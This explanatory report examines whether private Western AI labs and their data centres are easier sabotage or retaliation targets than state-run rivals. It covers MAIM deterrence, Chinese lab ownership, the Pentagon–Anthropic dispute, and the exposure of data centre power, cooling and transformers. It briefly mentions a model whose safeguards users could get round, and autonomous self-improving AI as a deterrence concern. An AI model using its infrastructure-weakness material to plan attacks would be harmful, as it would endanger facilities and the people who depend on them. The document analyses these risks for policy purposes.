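# Whether private Western AI labs are softer retaliation targets than state-run rivals

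## The claim, and what retaliation in kind means

Retaliation in kind means answering an attack with the same sort of attack on the same sort of target. For example, a government might discover that someone has sabotaged one of its AI projects, destroying months of work on a new model or shutting down a data centre. If its intelligence services concluded that a rival state was responsible, the government could consider damaging the rival's AI laboratories, data centres or chip suppliers in return.

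A common view is that authoritarian states would have the advantage if each side started breaking the other's AI. The most capable Western models come from frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs need enormous amounts of compute (specialised chips and the capacity they provide), and much of it is in data centres owned by hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All of these are private businesses in open societies. The rival, on this view, has a state-run programme, an AI project that a government owns or directs and whose security it provides. The West would therefore have the softer targets, and its threat to hit back would be a weak deterrent.

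Data centres have already been attacked in war. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. In December, Warwick (2026) reported in *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* that Iran's security chief had threatened more such strikes if the war with the United States resumes.

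### Where the claim comes from

A general version of the argument predates the present AI industry. In 2018 Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell, a British official on loan to the university (not the computer scientist), argued in *Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* that widely admired features of American society, such as free speech, the rule of law and lightly regulated markets, give authoritarian adversaries openings that the United States does not have against them. Most American networks are in private hands, and daily life depends on them. North Korea is the extreme case. It has little digital infrastructure for America's formidable cyber forces to damage, while the hack of Sony attributed to it cost the company up to $35 million. The security technologist Bruce Schneier agreed in *Are Free Societies at a Disadvantage in National Cybersecurity*, adding that a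 totalitarian country can take defensive measures that a free one cannot, and that some attacks that hurt a free country do not matter to a totalitarian one.

Goldsmith and Russell were writing about what they called soft operations: espionage, propaganda, the leaking of stolen information and low-level disruption, not the crippling of data centres. They also declined to say that the disadvantages of digitalisation outweigh the advantages for the United States. Extending their argument to the sabotage of AI requires new evidence.

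For AI itself, the bluntest statement is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI that drew on more than 100 interviews with specialists, including former special forces operators and lab researchers. It places the most important AI research in "badly secured private labs that are easy targets" for the Chinese Communist Party. Some of the national security professionals interviewed described an attack that might begin when China notices an American lab nearing a decisive breakthrough and copies what it needs. China then disrupts the lab's further work in some deniable way, and Chinese companies complete the breakthrough.

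In that story, the copying is espionage and only the disruption is sabotage. The two call for different evidence, because a company that leaks secrets may still be hard to disrupt. Much of what people know about poor security at the labs concerns theft, especially of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief can copy like a file.

### Preventive sabotage and MAIM

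Most writing about states attacking one another's AI concerns preventive sabotage rather than retaliation. The best-known account is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues begin from superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose one state is about to build it alone. If that state keeps control of the system, it could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. If it loses control, every state is in danger. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, both outcomes are bad for the rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and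 colleagues single out "intelligence recursion" as the activity worth deterring, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and engineer their own successors.

The rivals also have the means. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that hardware worth billions of dollars sits in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They call security at most labs remarkably lax, and they think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. The possible measures form an escalation ladder, with covert cyberattacks near the bottom and kinetic attacks (physical attacks such as missile strikes on data centres) near the top. If every government knows that its rivals can and would climb this ladder, an all-out bid for dominance no longer looks worthwhile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named the resulting standoff Mutual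 Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy.

To maintain a standoff of this kind, Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to make clear which steps would bring which response, and to let rivals see enough of their AI projects to check what is going on. States should also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to grow into a wider war. They advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation, which is awkward for anyone mainly worried that Western labs are soft targets. Deterrence is one part of a larger strategy, along with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and building up a country's own AI strength.

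In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney separates two claims that the original paper defends together: that MAIM describes how states will behave anyway, and that it is the safest path available. He breaks the first claim into three steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, it therefore attacks American AI projects, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these steps rough probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the ones before it, which multiply to about 25 per cent. Other critics doubt that states could see a rival's progress in time, or that the threat would deter a determined rival.

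Retaliation in kind is a response to an attack, whereas under MAIM a state strikes because it fears what a project will become, whether or not anyone has attacked the state. "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation", Hendrycks and Khoja write, in reply to critics who had judged it by the standards of nuclear deterrence. It doesn't depend on attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) either, because the risk of sabotage alone can deter a government. A state that wants to retaliate must first identify the attacker. In this respect retaliation over AI is closer to MAD, where the use of nuclear weapons provokes what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "in-kind response".

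A retaliating state also chooses its target differently from a preventive attacker. It goes after whoever attacked it rather than whichever project is ahead, and the culprit may have very little AI to lose. Delaney remarks that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because it cannot otherwise compete. A state retaliating in kind against such an attacker would have the means but hardly anything worth hitting, as with North Korea.

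Still, both acts could easily occur in one crisis, which could plausibly begin with a preventive strike of the kind described under MAIM. If China disabled an American data centre to slow a project it feared, the United States would have to decide whether to disable a Chinese one, and then deal with China's response, called counter-retaliation. The United States could also choose cross-domain retaliation, which means responding by other means, such as sanctions or force against a different kind of target. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for the United States to commit itself credibly to specific responses to attacks on its AI. Its examples are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, neither of which is retaliation in kind.

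### What makes a target soft

People call a target soft when they mean several different things. It helps to keep three quantities apart: what the attack costs the attacker, how likely it is to succeed, and how much damage it does if it succeeds. Damage in turn has two parts, the share of the victim's capacity that goes out of action and the number of months it stays out. Put together, the damage an attacker can expect for each dollar spent is

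(chance of success × share of capacity lost × months lost) ÷ cost of the attack

A soft target is one that an attacker can hit with little effort and a high chance of success. How much the attacker gains depends on the damage done. In its discussion of MAIM, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversaries that cannot carry out sabotage from those that can, but cannot do enough harm to the project that worries them.

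The figures in Harris and Harris show why the separation is useful. A former special forces operator who assessed a large American AI data centre judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris conclude that $20,000 to $30,000 could take a $2 billion facility out of use for more than six months. This conclusion rests on one expert's judgement about cost and another's about repair time. It doesn't include a probability of success or an estimate of how much of any lab's compute, let alone the country's, would be lost.

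That last number changes the result a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the site holds 5 per cent of a company's compute. Over a six-month outage, the company loses 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months of its full capacity, or about nine days. If the site holds half, the company loses three months. The $2 billion price is the same in both cases. Delaney counts attacks as effective only if they delay American AI development as a whole by at least six months, and a six-month outage at one building may fall far short of that.

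Besides obtaining equipment, an attacker has to find the target, learn which parts of it matter and get agents or malicious software into place. Secrecy can therefore make a site harder to attack even without extra guards or walls, but it doesn't shorten repairs afterwards.

None of the three quantities includes the later consequences for the attacker, such as retaliation, sanctions or lost allies. Hendrycks and colleagues treat diplomatic fallout separately from an attack's effect, and Delaney lists the fear of fierce American retaliation as a reason China might hold back even from attacks that would work. A data centre in Virginia could be easy to damage and still be very dangerous to attack. If "soft" took that danger into account, American sites would count as hard because the American military is strong, even if the sites themselves were badly protected.

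### The five premises

With those terms in place, the claim comes apart into five premises:

1. Western frontier labs are private companies, and rival AI projects are state-run programmes.
2. Private labs in open societies are easier to hit.
3. State-run programmes are harder to hit.
4. The side with the easier targets suffers the greater loss.
5. Western threats to answer in kind are therefore less credible.

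The useful evidence is who owns each leading developer, who pays for its compute, who can give it orders and who guards it. Ownership is at least partly a matter of record. The answers can differ for the same company. Delaney notes that treating China as a single decision-maker is "somewhat accurate", while in the United States many private companies make the key decisions about AI. That comparison doesn't establish who guards the developers.

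To show that private labs are easier to hit, one would want records of actual intrusions and outages, along with findings from outside experts whom companies have let test their defences. Examples of poor security at a private lab are not enough, because the claim is comparative. The evidence also has to cover government sites in the same countries, and it has to separate the effect of private ownership from the effect of openness, since a state laboratory in a democracy is open but not privately owned.

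For state-run programmes, the natural evidence is the record of foreign services' attempts to sabotage secret, heavily guarded projects. But a closed state can keep a successful attack quiet for years, which is harder for American companies because they face reporters, courts, shareholders and sometimes their own whistleblowers. A short list of known breaches may therefore reflect good defences or good censorship, and it is impossible to tell which from the list alone.

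Working out whether an attack on the easier target also causes the greater loss requires the same kind of calculation as above, done for whole countries. It needs figures on how much compute each side has, how concentrated it is, how quickly each side could replace what it lost, and how much the rest of the economy depends on the same machines. A side with more compute can lose more of it and still be ahead. Schneier's remark that some attacks do not matter to a totalitarian country is also about how much a loss hurts, not how easy the attack was.

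The premise about threats depends on the others, but less directly than the word "therefore" suggests. The United States could strike a Chinese lab even if American labs were poorly secured. But China could then strike again, and a government that expects to lose more in the next round may decide not to start it. A threat is credible to the extent that an opponent believes it would be carried out, so an opponent who can see that the government fears the next round will discount its threat.

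Past decisions are the best evidence of whether governments reason this way, and Goldsmith and Russell describe one. In 2012 Iranian attacks disrupted the websites of American banks. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, later recalled that officials had prepared cyberattacks against those responsible. They dropped the plan after Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner argued that the banks could not withstand the counter-retaliation. Goldsmith and Russell allow that other aims, such as protecting the pending nuclear deal with Iran, may also have played a part. They add that the United States might still have the upper hand once an attack is grave enough to justify military force. So it matters a good deal whether an opponent thinks that destroying a major data centre would justify such force.

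## What private and state ownership change about protection

The first premise, that Western labs are private and rival projects are state-run, combines four separate facts about a project: who owns it, who directs its work, how open the society around it is, and who defends it. At a nuclear weapons laboratory these tend to go together, since the state owns the site, decides what research is done and posts the guards. But a private arms manufacturer can have ordinary shareholders and still take most of its orders from one government and work under that government's security rules.

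Only the last of the four is itself a form of protection. The other three matter to the extent that they change who pays for the defences, who receives intelligence warnings and how much an attacker can learn from public sources.

| Developer | Owner | Who directs it | Society | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Private investors | Management, with a growing government say over releases | Open | The company on site and online; the armed forces beyond that |
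| DeepSeek | Mostly its founder | The founder, within Beijing's limits | Closed | Probably the same split; the state's role inside the lab is poorly documented |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent | Mostly private investors; the state has 1 per cent of some subsidiaries | Management, under party-state influence | Closed | As for DeepSeek |
| G42, Humain | State-linked investors | Management close to the ruling families | Closed | The site's operator, sometimes an American company; the host state's forces |
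| Iran's university computing centres | The state | Universities and ministries | Closed | The university on site; Iran's armed forces beyond that |

The American labs are privately owned, as the premise assumes. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to private investors, and Google is part of Alphabet, which trades on the stock market. But Washington has become more involved in what they do. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement under which labs give federal officials access to new models for 30 days before release. The government also made Anthropic temporarily restrict access to one model, Fable 5, because officials believed that users could get round its safeguards. The essay calls this trend "soft nationalization", in which the government gains a say in who may use the companies' models and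 when, without taking ownership.

### Who owns the Chinese labs

China has state laboratories, such as the Beijing Academy of AI, but private companies build its best-known models. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the shareholders of five leading start-ups through Chinese company filings and found that none began as a state-owned company. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, holds 81.6 per cent of its Chinese operating company, and a national AI fund holds 0.28 per cent.

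Despite its small stake, the state fund got better terms than DeepSeek's other investors. DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in 2026, raising about $7.4 billion. The other investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported. The fund still cannot outvote Liang, so the exception probably reflects DeepSeek's need for good relations with Beijing rather than who runs the company.

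Moonshot, another of the five, appears entirely private from its list of direct shareholders. WireScreen traced those shareholders to their ultimate owners and found that 18 government bodies together hold 18.1 per cent. The largest holder among them is the national pension fund, with 7.4 per cent. Public pension funds in the United States also invest in private technology companies, so a stake of this kind is weak evidence of political control. The filings also cover only companies inside China, so they don't show the shareholders of the foreign parent companies that some of these groups have had.

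The state has used a more targeted tool at the big platforms, the "golden share", a small stake that can carry rights far beyond its size. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024) describes how funds tied to China's internet regulator bought 1 per cent stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. After the ByteDance purchase in 2021, a director with long experience at the regulator joined the subsidiary's board, with a say over business strategy, investment plans and mergers and a vote on the group's top three executives. As far as Sayari could tell, the purpose was to control media and content. The Alibaba stake was in a subsidiary connected with a video site and a web browser, businesses not closely related to training AI models.

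In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) examine company constitutions and procurement contracts and reach a similar view of the AI sector as a whole. They find that the state is typically a minority investor that influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares and leaves daily operations to private managers, often the founders. They acknowledge that public documents do not capture every channel of state influence. In China, the undocumented channels could well be the important ones.

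### How far Beijing directs them

Beijing's influence over the conditions the labs work in is easier to see than its influence over their research. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) quotes an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Much of what the government provides is electricity and compute. Since 2022 a national programme called East Data, West Computing has steered data centres towards hubs in western and northern regions such as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheap. State and private companies then compete to build and use them. The government also uses procurement rules, tax breaks and informal guidance to push state-linked clouds and data centres away from chips made by the American company Nvidia and towards domestic ones.

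In the sharpest recent intervention, some AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval before they travel abroad, Bloomberg reported in May 2026. The report, which ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) carries in full, relies on unnamed sources, and the number of people affected is unclear. Those notified include founders, researchers and executives. China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists and executives at state firms, and some private AI engineers already had to report their trips, but requiring employees of private companies to get permission is unusual. Officials reportedly choose individuals by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer.

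Beijing has also acted on companies and technology. It demanded that Meta unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore, and according to the Financial Times it barred two of the firm's co-founders from leaving the country during the investigation. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process days later for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. Foreigners may still use restricted models through a website or an app, but Beijing wants more control over transfers of the underlying technology, such as running a model on servers abroad.

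Observers disagree about how much the Chinese state directs AI development. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes a "new national system" in which the party-state mobilises state institutions, elite labs and firms together, with AI targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* analysed China's official registers of AI services and concluded that private companies drive development, and that leading developers specialise in different areas instead of following a common plan. RAND's *Full Stack* also attributes most of the growth to private firms, with help from the state. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as direction. A government can set targets for the whole economy and still let DeepSeek decide what to train next. Beijing's control also changes over time. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes light regulation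 and heavy investment up to early 2020, then a crackdown on technology companies that lasted until late 2022.

Chinese labs are not obviously closer to their military than American labs are to theirs. The Cairo Review essay finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in military work, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies use models from American labs. The Pentagon evidently disagrees about the Chinese labs, since it added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026.

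Little of the evidence on protection concerns defence against sabotage. Travel permits, export registration and the Manus case all serve to keep talent and technology inside China. They might make espionage harder, since a researcher who never goes abroad is harder for a foreign service to recruit, but they don't guard buildings or fix vulnerable networks. DeepSeek is hard to call a state-run programme because it is privately owned, though the government limits what it may do. There is no good public evidence on who secures it. The first premise is right about the Western labs but wrong about who owns most of their Chinese competitors, and its claim about security is an assumption.

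### The Gulf and Iran

State ownership is clearer in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in 2025, and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates has chaired G42, an Abu Dhabi company that also has private investors such as Microsoft. But an AI developer and the data centre it uses can have different owners, and a third party may operate the site. Brookings notes that the risks of a site abroad depend partly on whether an American hyperscaler or a foreign company runs it. Local law applies in either case, and the host government may be able to make the company disclose data or change its operations.

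The Amazon sites that Iranian drones damaged in March belonged to an American company, but they stood in monarchies with little political openness, and governments were responsible for defending them against drones. The claim that private labs are softer targets doesn't cover this combination, because it usually pairs a closed society and state defence with state ownership. One attack can't show which of these features mattered, if any did, but it does show that a private company's data centre can depend on the air defences of a government that the company's home country doesn't control. Brookings adds that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the machines' physical safety.

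Iran's best-known academic supercomputer, Simorgh, belongs to Amirkabir University of Technology, a public university in Tehran. Iran is a closed society, but a university campus still has students, visitors and a published address. State ownership doesn't by itself give a computing centre the guards or underground halls of a uranium enrichment plant. The government also has to decide that the centre is worth the expense.

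### The firm's loss and the country's loss

Ownership could still affect security through incentives. A company has reason to base its security spending on its own potential losses, but an attack on a frontier lab may also hurt many people who don't own any of it.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance of an attack that would cost a lab $200 million and the country, including the lab, $5 billion. The expected losses are then $20 million for the lab and $500 million for the country. A defence that would certainly stop the attack costs $50 million.

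- For the lab: $20 million − $50 million = a loss of $30 million
- For the country: $500 million − $50 million = a gain of $450 million

The lab's managers would turn the defence down, and on their own figures they would be right, because the lab bears only 4 per cent of the expected loss and would need to bear more than 10 per cent for the defence to pay for itself. The remaining $480 million falls on others, which economists call an externality. It might include lost work at businesses that depend on the lab's models, or a military advantage that passes to a rival state.

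The lab and the country would disagree about buying the defence only if it cost between $20 million and $500 million. At $5 million the lab would buy it to protect itself, and at $600 million it would be a bad purchase even for the country. Locks, backups and ordinary network security probably fall below that range for a large lab, since criminals and accidents threaten it anyway. A company is most likely to skip the expensive measures that only a hostile state would make necessary.

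The high value of the leading labs and the competition between them can narrow the gap or even reverse it. The Decoder put the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic both near $1 trillion, so an attack that took 1 per cent off either company's value would cost its shareholders about $10 billion, and they would want their managers to spend heavily to prevent it. Competition matters because customers can switch labs. If sabotage takes one American lab offline and its customers move to another, the first company might lose $300 million in sales, while the country loses much less because most of the money stays at home. The company then has more reason than the country to pay for protection. The example with the $500 million loss, by contrast, describes an attack whose harm spreads well beyond the victim's customers, such as one that sets back the whole country's AI development.

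The same is true in China, where Liang would bear most of DeepSeek's private loss from an attack and other people would bear the rest of the harm. A government that owns a programme outright has reason to count the full $500 million, which is the best argument for expecting state-run programmes to be better protected. But the official in charge may not count it that way, because that person answers for a budget and a deadline and may never have to answer for weak protection if no attack comes. State bodies have also suffered serious breaches, so it would be unwise to assume that public ownership ensures adequate protection.

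### What companies lack and what they have

Private labs cannot buy some kinds of protection. No frontier lab has fighter aircraft or a network of agents abroad, and American law forbids companies from breaking into an attacker's computers in response. A lab can hire investigators, go to court and ask the government for help. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that securing very powerful AI may be beyond the private sector, and cites a RAND finding that labs may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights without government assistance. That finding concerns theft, but it applies partly to sabotage because an intruder who can copy a model may also be able to damage it. It doesn't show how well a lab could recover.

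Private companies in China, like those in the United States, have no air force of their own. The Chinese military defends the airspace over Guizhou whether a data centre there belongs to Tencent or to the province. In both countries, ownership matters mainly if the government would do less to protect a private site than its own. It might, for instance, station air defences around military bases first or withhold an intelligence warning from people without security clearances. A government can change either practice without buying the company. Delaney expects Washington to manage such risks more actively if China attacks American AI projects. The government would decide whether to retaliate, whoever owned the site.

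Physical protection has limits even with a state's help. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming equipment and air defence systems as available but costly measures, which may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. These limits come from the weapons and the buildings, so they would also apply to a government-owned site.

The largest companies do have money and skilled engineers. Brookings cites projections that hyperscalers' capital spending alone could pass a trillion dollars by 2027. The $50 million defence in the example would be one twenty-thousandth of that. A company that objected to the cost would therefore be unwilling to pay rather than unable, and a modest change in incentives could have a large effect.

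Private companies are now highly skilled in at least one field, cybersecurity, where the state was usually assumed to be more capable. The Cairo Review essay cites reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, has used Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic has placed engineers inside the agency to help. In the Fable 5 affair, Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the problem. An intelligence service still knows things about foreign attackers that no company can learn, but it now gets some of its best technical tools from private companies. These examples don't show whether a lab applies the same skill to its own defences.

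### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

This assumes that a lab and its government will cooperate when it matters, but in 2026 a leading American lab and the Pentagon faced each other in court.

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reported. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The formal letters followed on 3 March.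 Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) says that no American company had received this designation before.

Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March, and the courts disagreed. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that a San Francisco judge blocked the government's measures later that month. The court later ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The federal appeals court in Washington, which was considering a designation under a different law, left it in force in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the Pentagon's need to secure vital AI technology during an active conflict. A panel of that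 court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September.

According to the summary of Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

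Anthropic's dispute with the government was about how the military may use a model, and there is no sign that the government withdrew any protection from the company. Relations did not break down completely, since officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos while the lawsuits went on, and Anthropic engineers were at the NSA. The dispute is more likely to have damaged trust. A company that fears punishment may be slower to tell officials about an intrusion, and officials who have called a supplier a security risk may hesitate to share secret warnings with it. Nobody has shown that either has happened.

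The case also shows how far an American lab is from being a state-run programme. Anthropic refused its government's terms, sued, and won in one of two courts. Chinese founders also run private companies, but they have no comparable protection against Beijing because their society is less open. According to the Cairo Review essay, however, Chinese analysts took the clash as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override the government's security claims once AI becomes strategically important. If Chinese leaders share that view, they may treat an attack on Anthropic as an attack on an arm of the American state, even though the company is privately owned. The Pentagon would then have to help defend Anthropic or retaliate on its behalf, despite having shut it out of Pentagon contracts.

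## Exposure of Western data centres: sites, power and parts

The largest American AI data centres are easy to find, whoever ends up defending them. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a public database from a research institute that studies trends in AI, covers 99 sites, most of them in the United States. Their computing equipment has a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts (GW). Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. These are the five largest:

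| Site | Owner or operator | Power for computing (megawatts) | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 |
| New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene (for OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used by AI companies. The five sites have 28 per cent of the power capacity in the database, and Colossus 2 alone has 8 per cent. Sites are also somewhat clustered geographically, with 15 of the 99 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since mid-2024.

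### How outsiders find the sites

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers gather information on data centres. They usually start with company announcements and news stories, then look for details in permits. American builders have to file permit applications with local authorities, many of which post them online. A site with diesel backup generators needs an air quality permit, and the application may include the address, the owner and even blueprints. Satellite images show construction progress. When the researchers knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in one Mississippi county, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and identified the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, they had six estimates of each building's power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts.

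Public sources reveal less about what goes on inside. Labs often keep their rental deals with cloud companies secret, so Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know who uses a site or how much of it they use. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling equipment, and small sites may escape notice altogether. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. A government that wanted to punish one lab might damage a building that mostly served somebody else. That is less likely at the largest sites, whose main tenants are often publicly known.

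Public information about Western data centres probably matters less than is commonly thought, because China has its own reconnaissance satellites and would find a gigawatt data centre without a public database. American permits do give it more detail and earlier notice, sometimes before a building exists. The public record is more useful to weaker attackers without satellites.

Outsiders can also track Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing, and projects 351 megawatts by early 2028. Epoch AI's database contains far more American sites, partly because the United States has more of them and partly because its coverage of other countries is still growing, so the smaller number of Chinese entries is a poor measure of how well China hides its data centres.

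Visibility also has benefits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that satellite images could help governments monitor future agreements on AI. Rivals also need to see each other's projects under MAIM.

### Power and heat

The chips in an AI data centre turn huge amounts of electricity into heat, so they have to stop if either the power or the cooling fails. An attacker can therefore shut them down without reaching them. Brookings names cooling systems, transformers and generators as components whose loss can take a large computing cluster offline.

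Epoch AI's cost model puts a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking and $12 billion on the building, land and utilities. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* reports that electrical equipment makes up less than 10 per cent of the total cost, yet a delay to any one element of the power chain can hold up a whole project. Once a site is running, billions of dollars' worth of chips can still sit idle if a much cheaper machine they depend on is unavailable.

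The most important of these machines are large transformers, which reduce the high voltage of transmission lines to a level a site can use. They usually stand outdoors in a substation near the building. Cooling equipment is also hard to enclose because it has to release heat into the air. Modern AI sites produce so much heat that cooling units typically cover the roof or surround the building, which is one way Epoch AI's researchers tell a data centre from a warehouse. Walls and screens can protect some of this equipment, but the power lines that feed a site may run for many miles through open country.

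Operators have often installed enough backup generators to power the whole site if the grid fails, but Epoch AI finds that backup capacity sometimes falls well short of peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. Some developers build their own power plants next to the site. This makes them less dependent on the grid, but Brookings notes that such plants need gas turbines, which are in short supply. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) treats supply-chain weaknesses as a problem for grid-connected, on-site and off-grid power.

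A government supercomputer of the same size would need the same transformers and give off the same heat.

### Gladstone AI's site visit

The best-known evidence that an attack could be cheap comes from Gladstone AI's investigation. In November 2024, Harris and Harris joined former special forces operators and intelligence professionals on a visit to a working data centre that housed AI clusters for hyperscalers. They also talked to people responsible for security at such sites. From this work, they estimated that disabling a $2 billion facility would cost $20,000 to $30,000.

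The visitors found the site's security uneven. The server halls were difficult to photograph, for instance, but some other precautions were missing. Harris and Harris blame the lack of a common standard. Operators mostly provide the security that their customer contracts require, which doesn't necessarily include protection against foreign special forces. The team also found that some components are on back-order for years and highly exposed "even in the most secure builds".

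There are good reasons to be careful with these findings. The experts are anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out the component and the method at their sources' request. That was responsible, but it prevents outside engineers from checking whether the attack would work, and nobody tested it. The operator who gave the $20,000 figure assumed that the attacker already had the parts, and the figure may leave out the cost of getting people into the country and keeping them hidden. Harris and Harris were also arguing for urgent spending on security. Above all, they assessed only one American site and had no Chinese or government site to compare it with.

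The site was also small by current standards. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, $2 billion buys about 53 megawatts of computing power if the price includes the chips, or about 167 megawatts if it covers only the building and its utilities. That is between 0.3 and 1 per cent of the capacity in the database. Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion on the same model. A method that works on a small site might also work on a much bigger one, but the investigation doesn't establish that, and larger sites can have several substations and many separate buildings.

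Harris and Harris say that part of the problem is easy to solve. One of the operators thought that "simple and cheap add-ons" would block the least expensive versions of the attack. If so, ignorance is a more likely explanation than poor incentives for why the company hadn't already installed them, because the cost example in the previous section suggests that a lab will buy a cheap defence in its own interest. Harris and Harris know of no widely cited security assessment that considered this threat, and they argue that companies cannot know the methods foreign states use. A government could tell them. There is no public record of whether data centre operators have made the changes since the report came out in April 2025.

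### How long repairs would take

The site's security lead expected repairs to take six months to a year. Transformers are the repair on which there is most public evidence.

Buyers of large transformers now face a long wait, but sources disagree about how long. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Power Magazine reported an average of 128 weeks, about two and a half years, from a survey in the second quarter of 2025. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) quotes PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, and Tom's Hardware relays an estimate of up to five. Much of the spread comes from comparing averages with worst cases and medium-sized units with very large ones. Even the low estimates are long for an industry that expects to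 build a data centre in under 18 months.

The shortage may be easing. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply fell 30 per cent short of American demand for power transformers in 2025 and puts the gap at 15 per cent for 2026. Rystad Energy expects much new factory capacity to open this year, with the United States adding the most.

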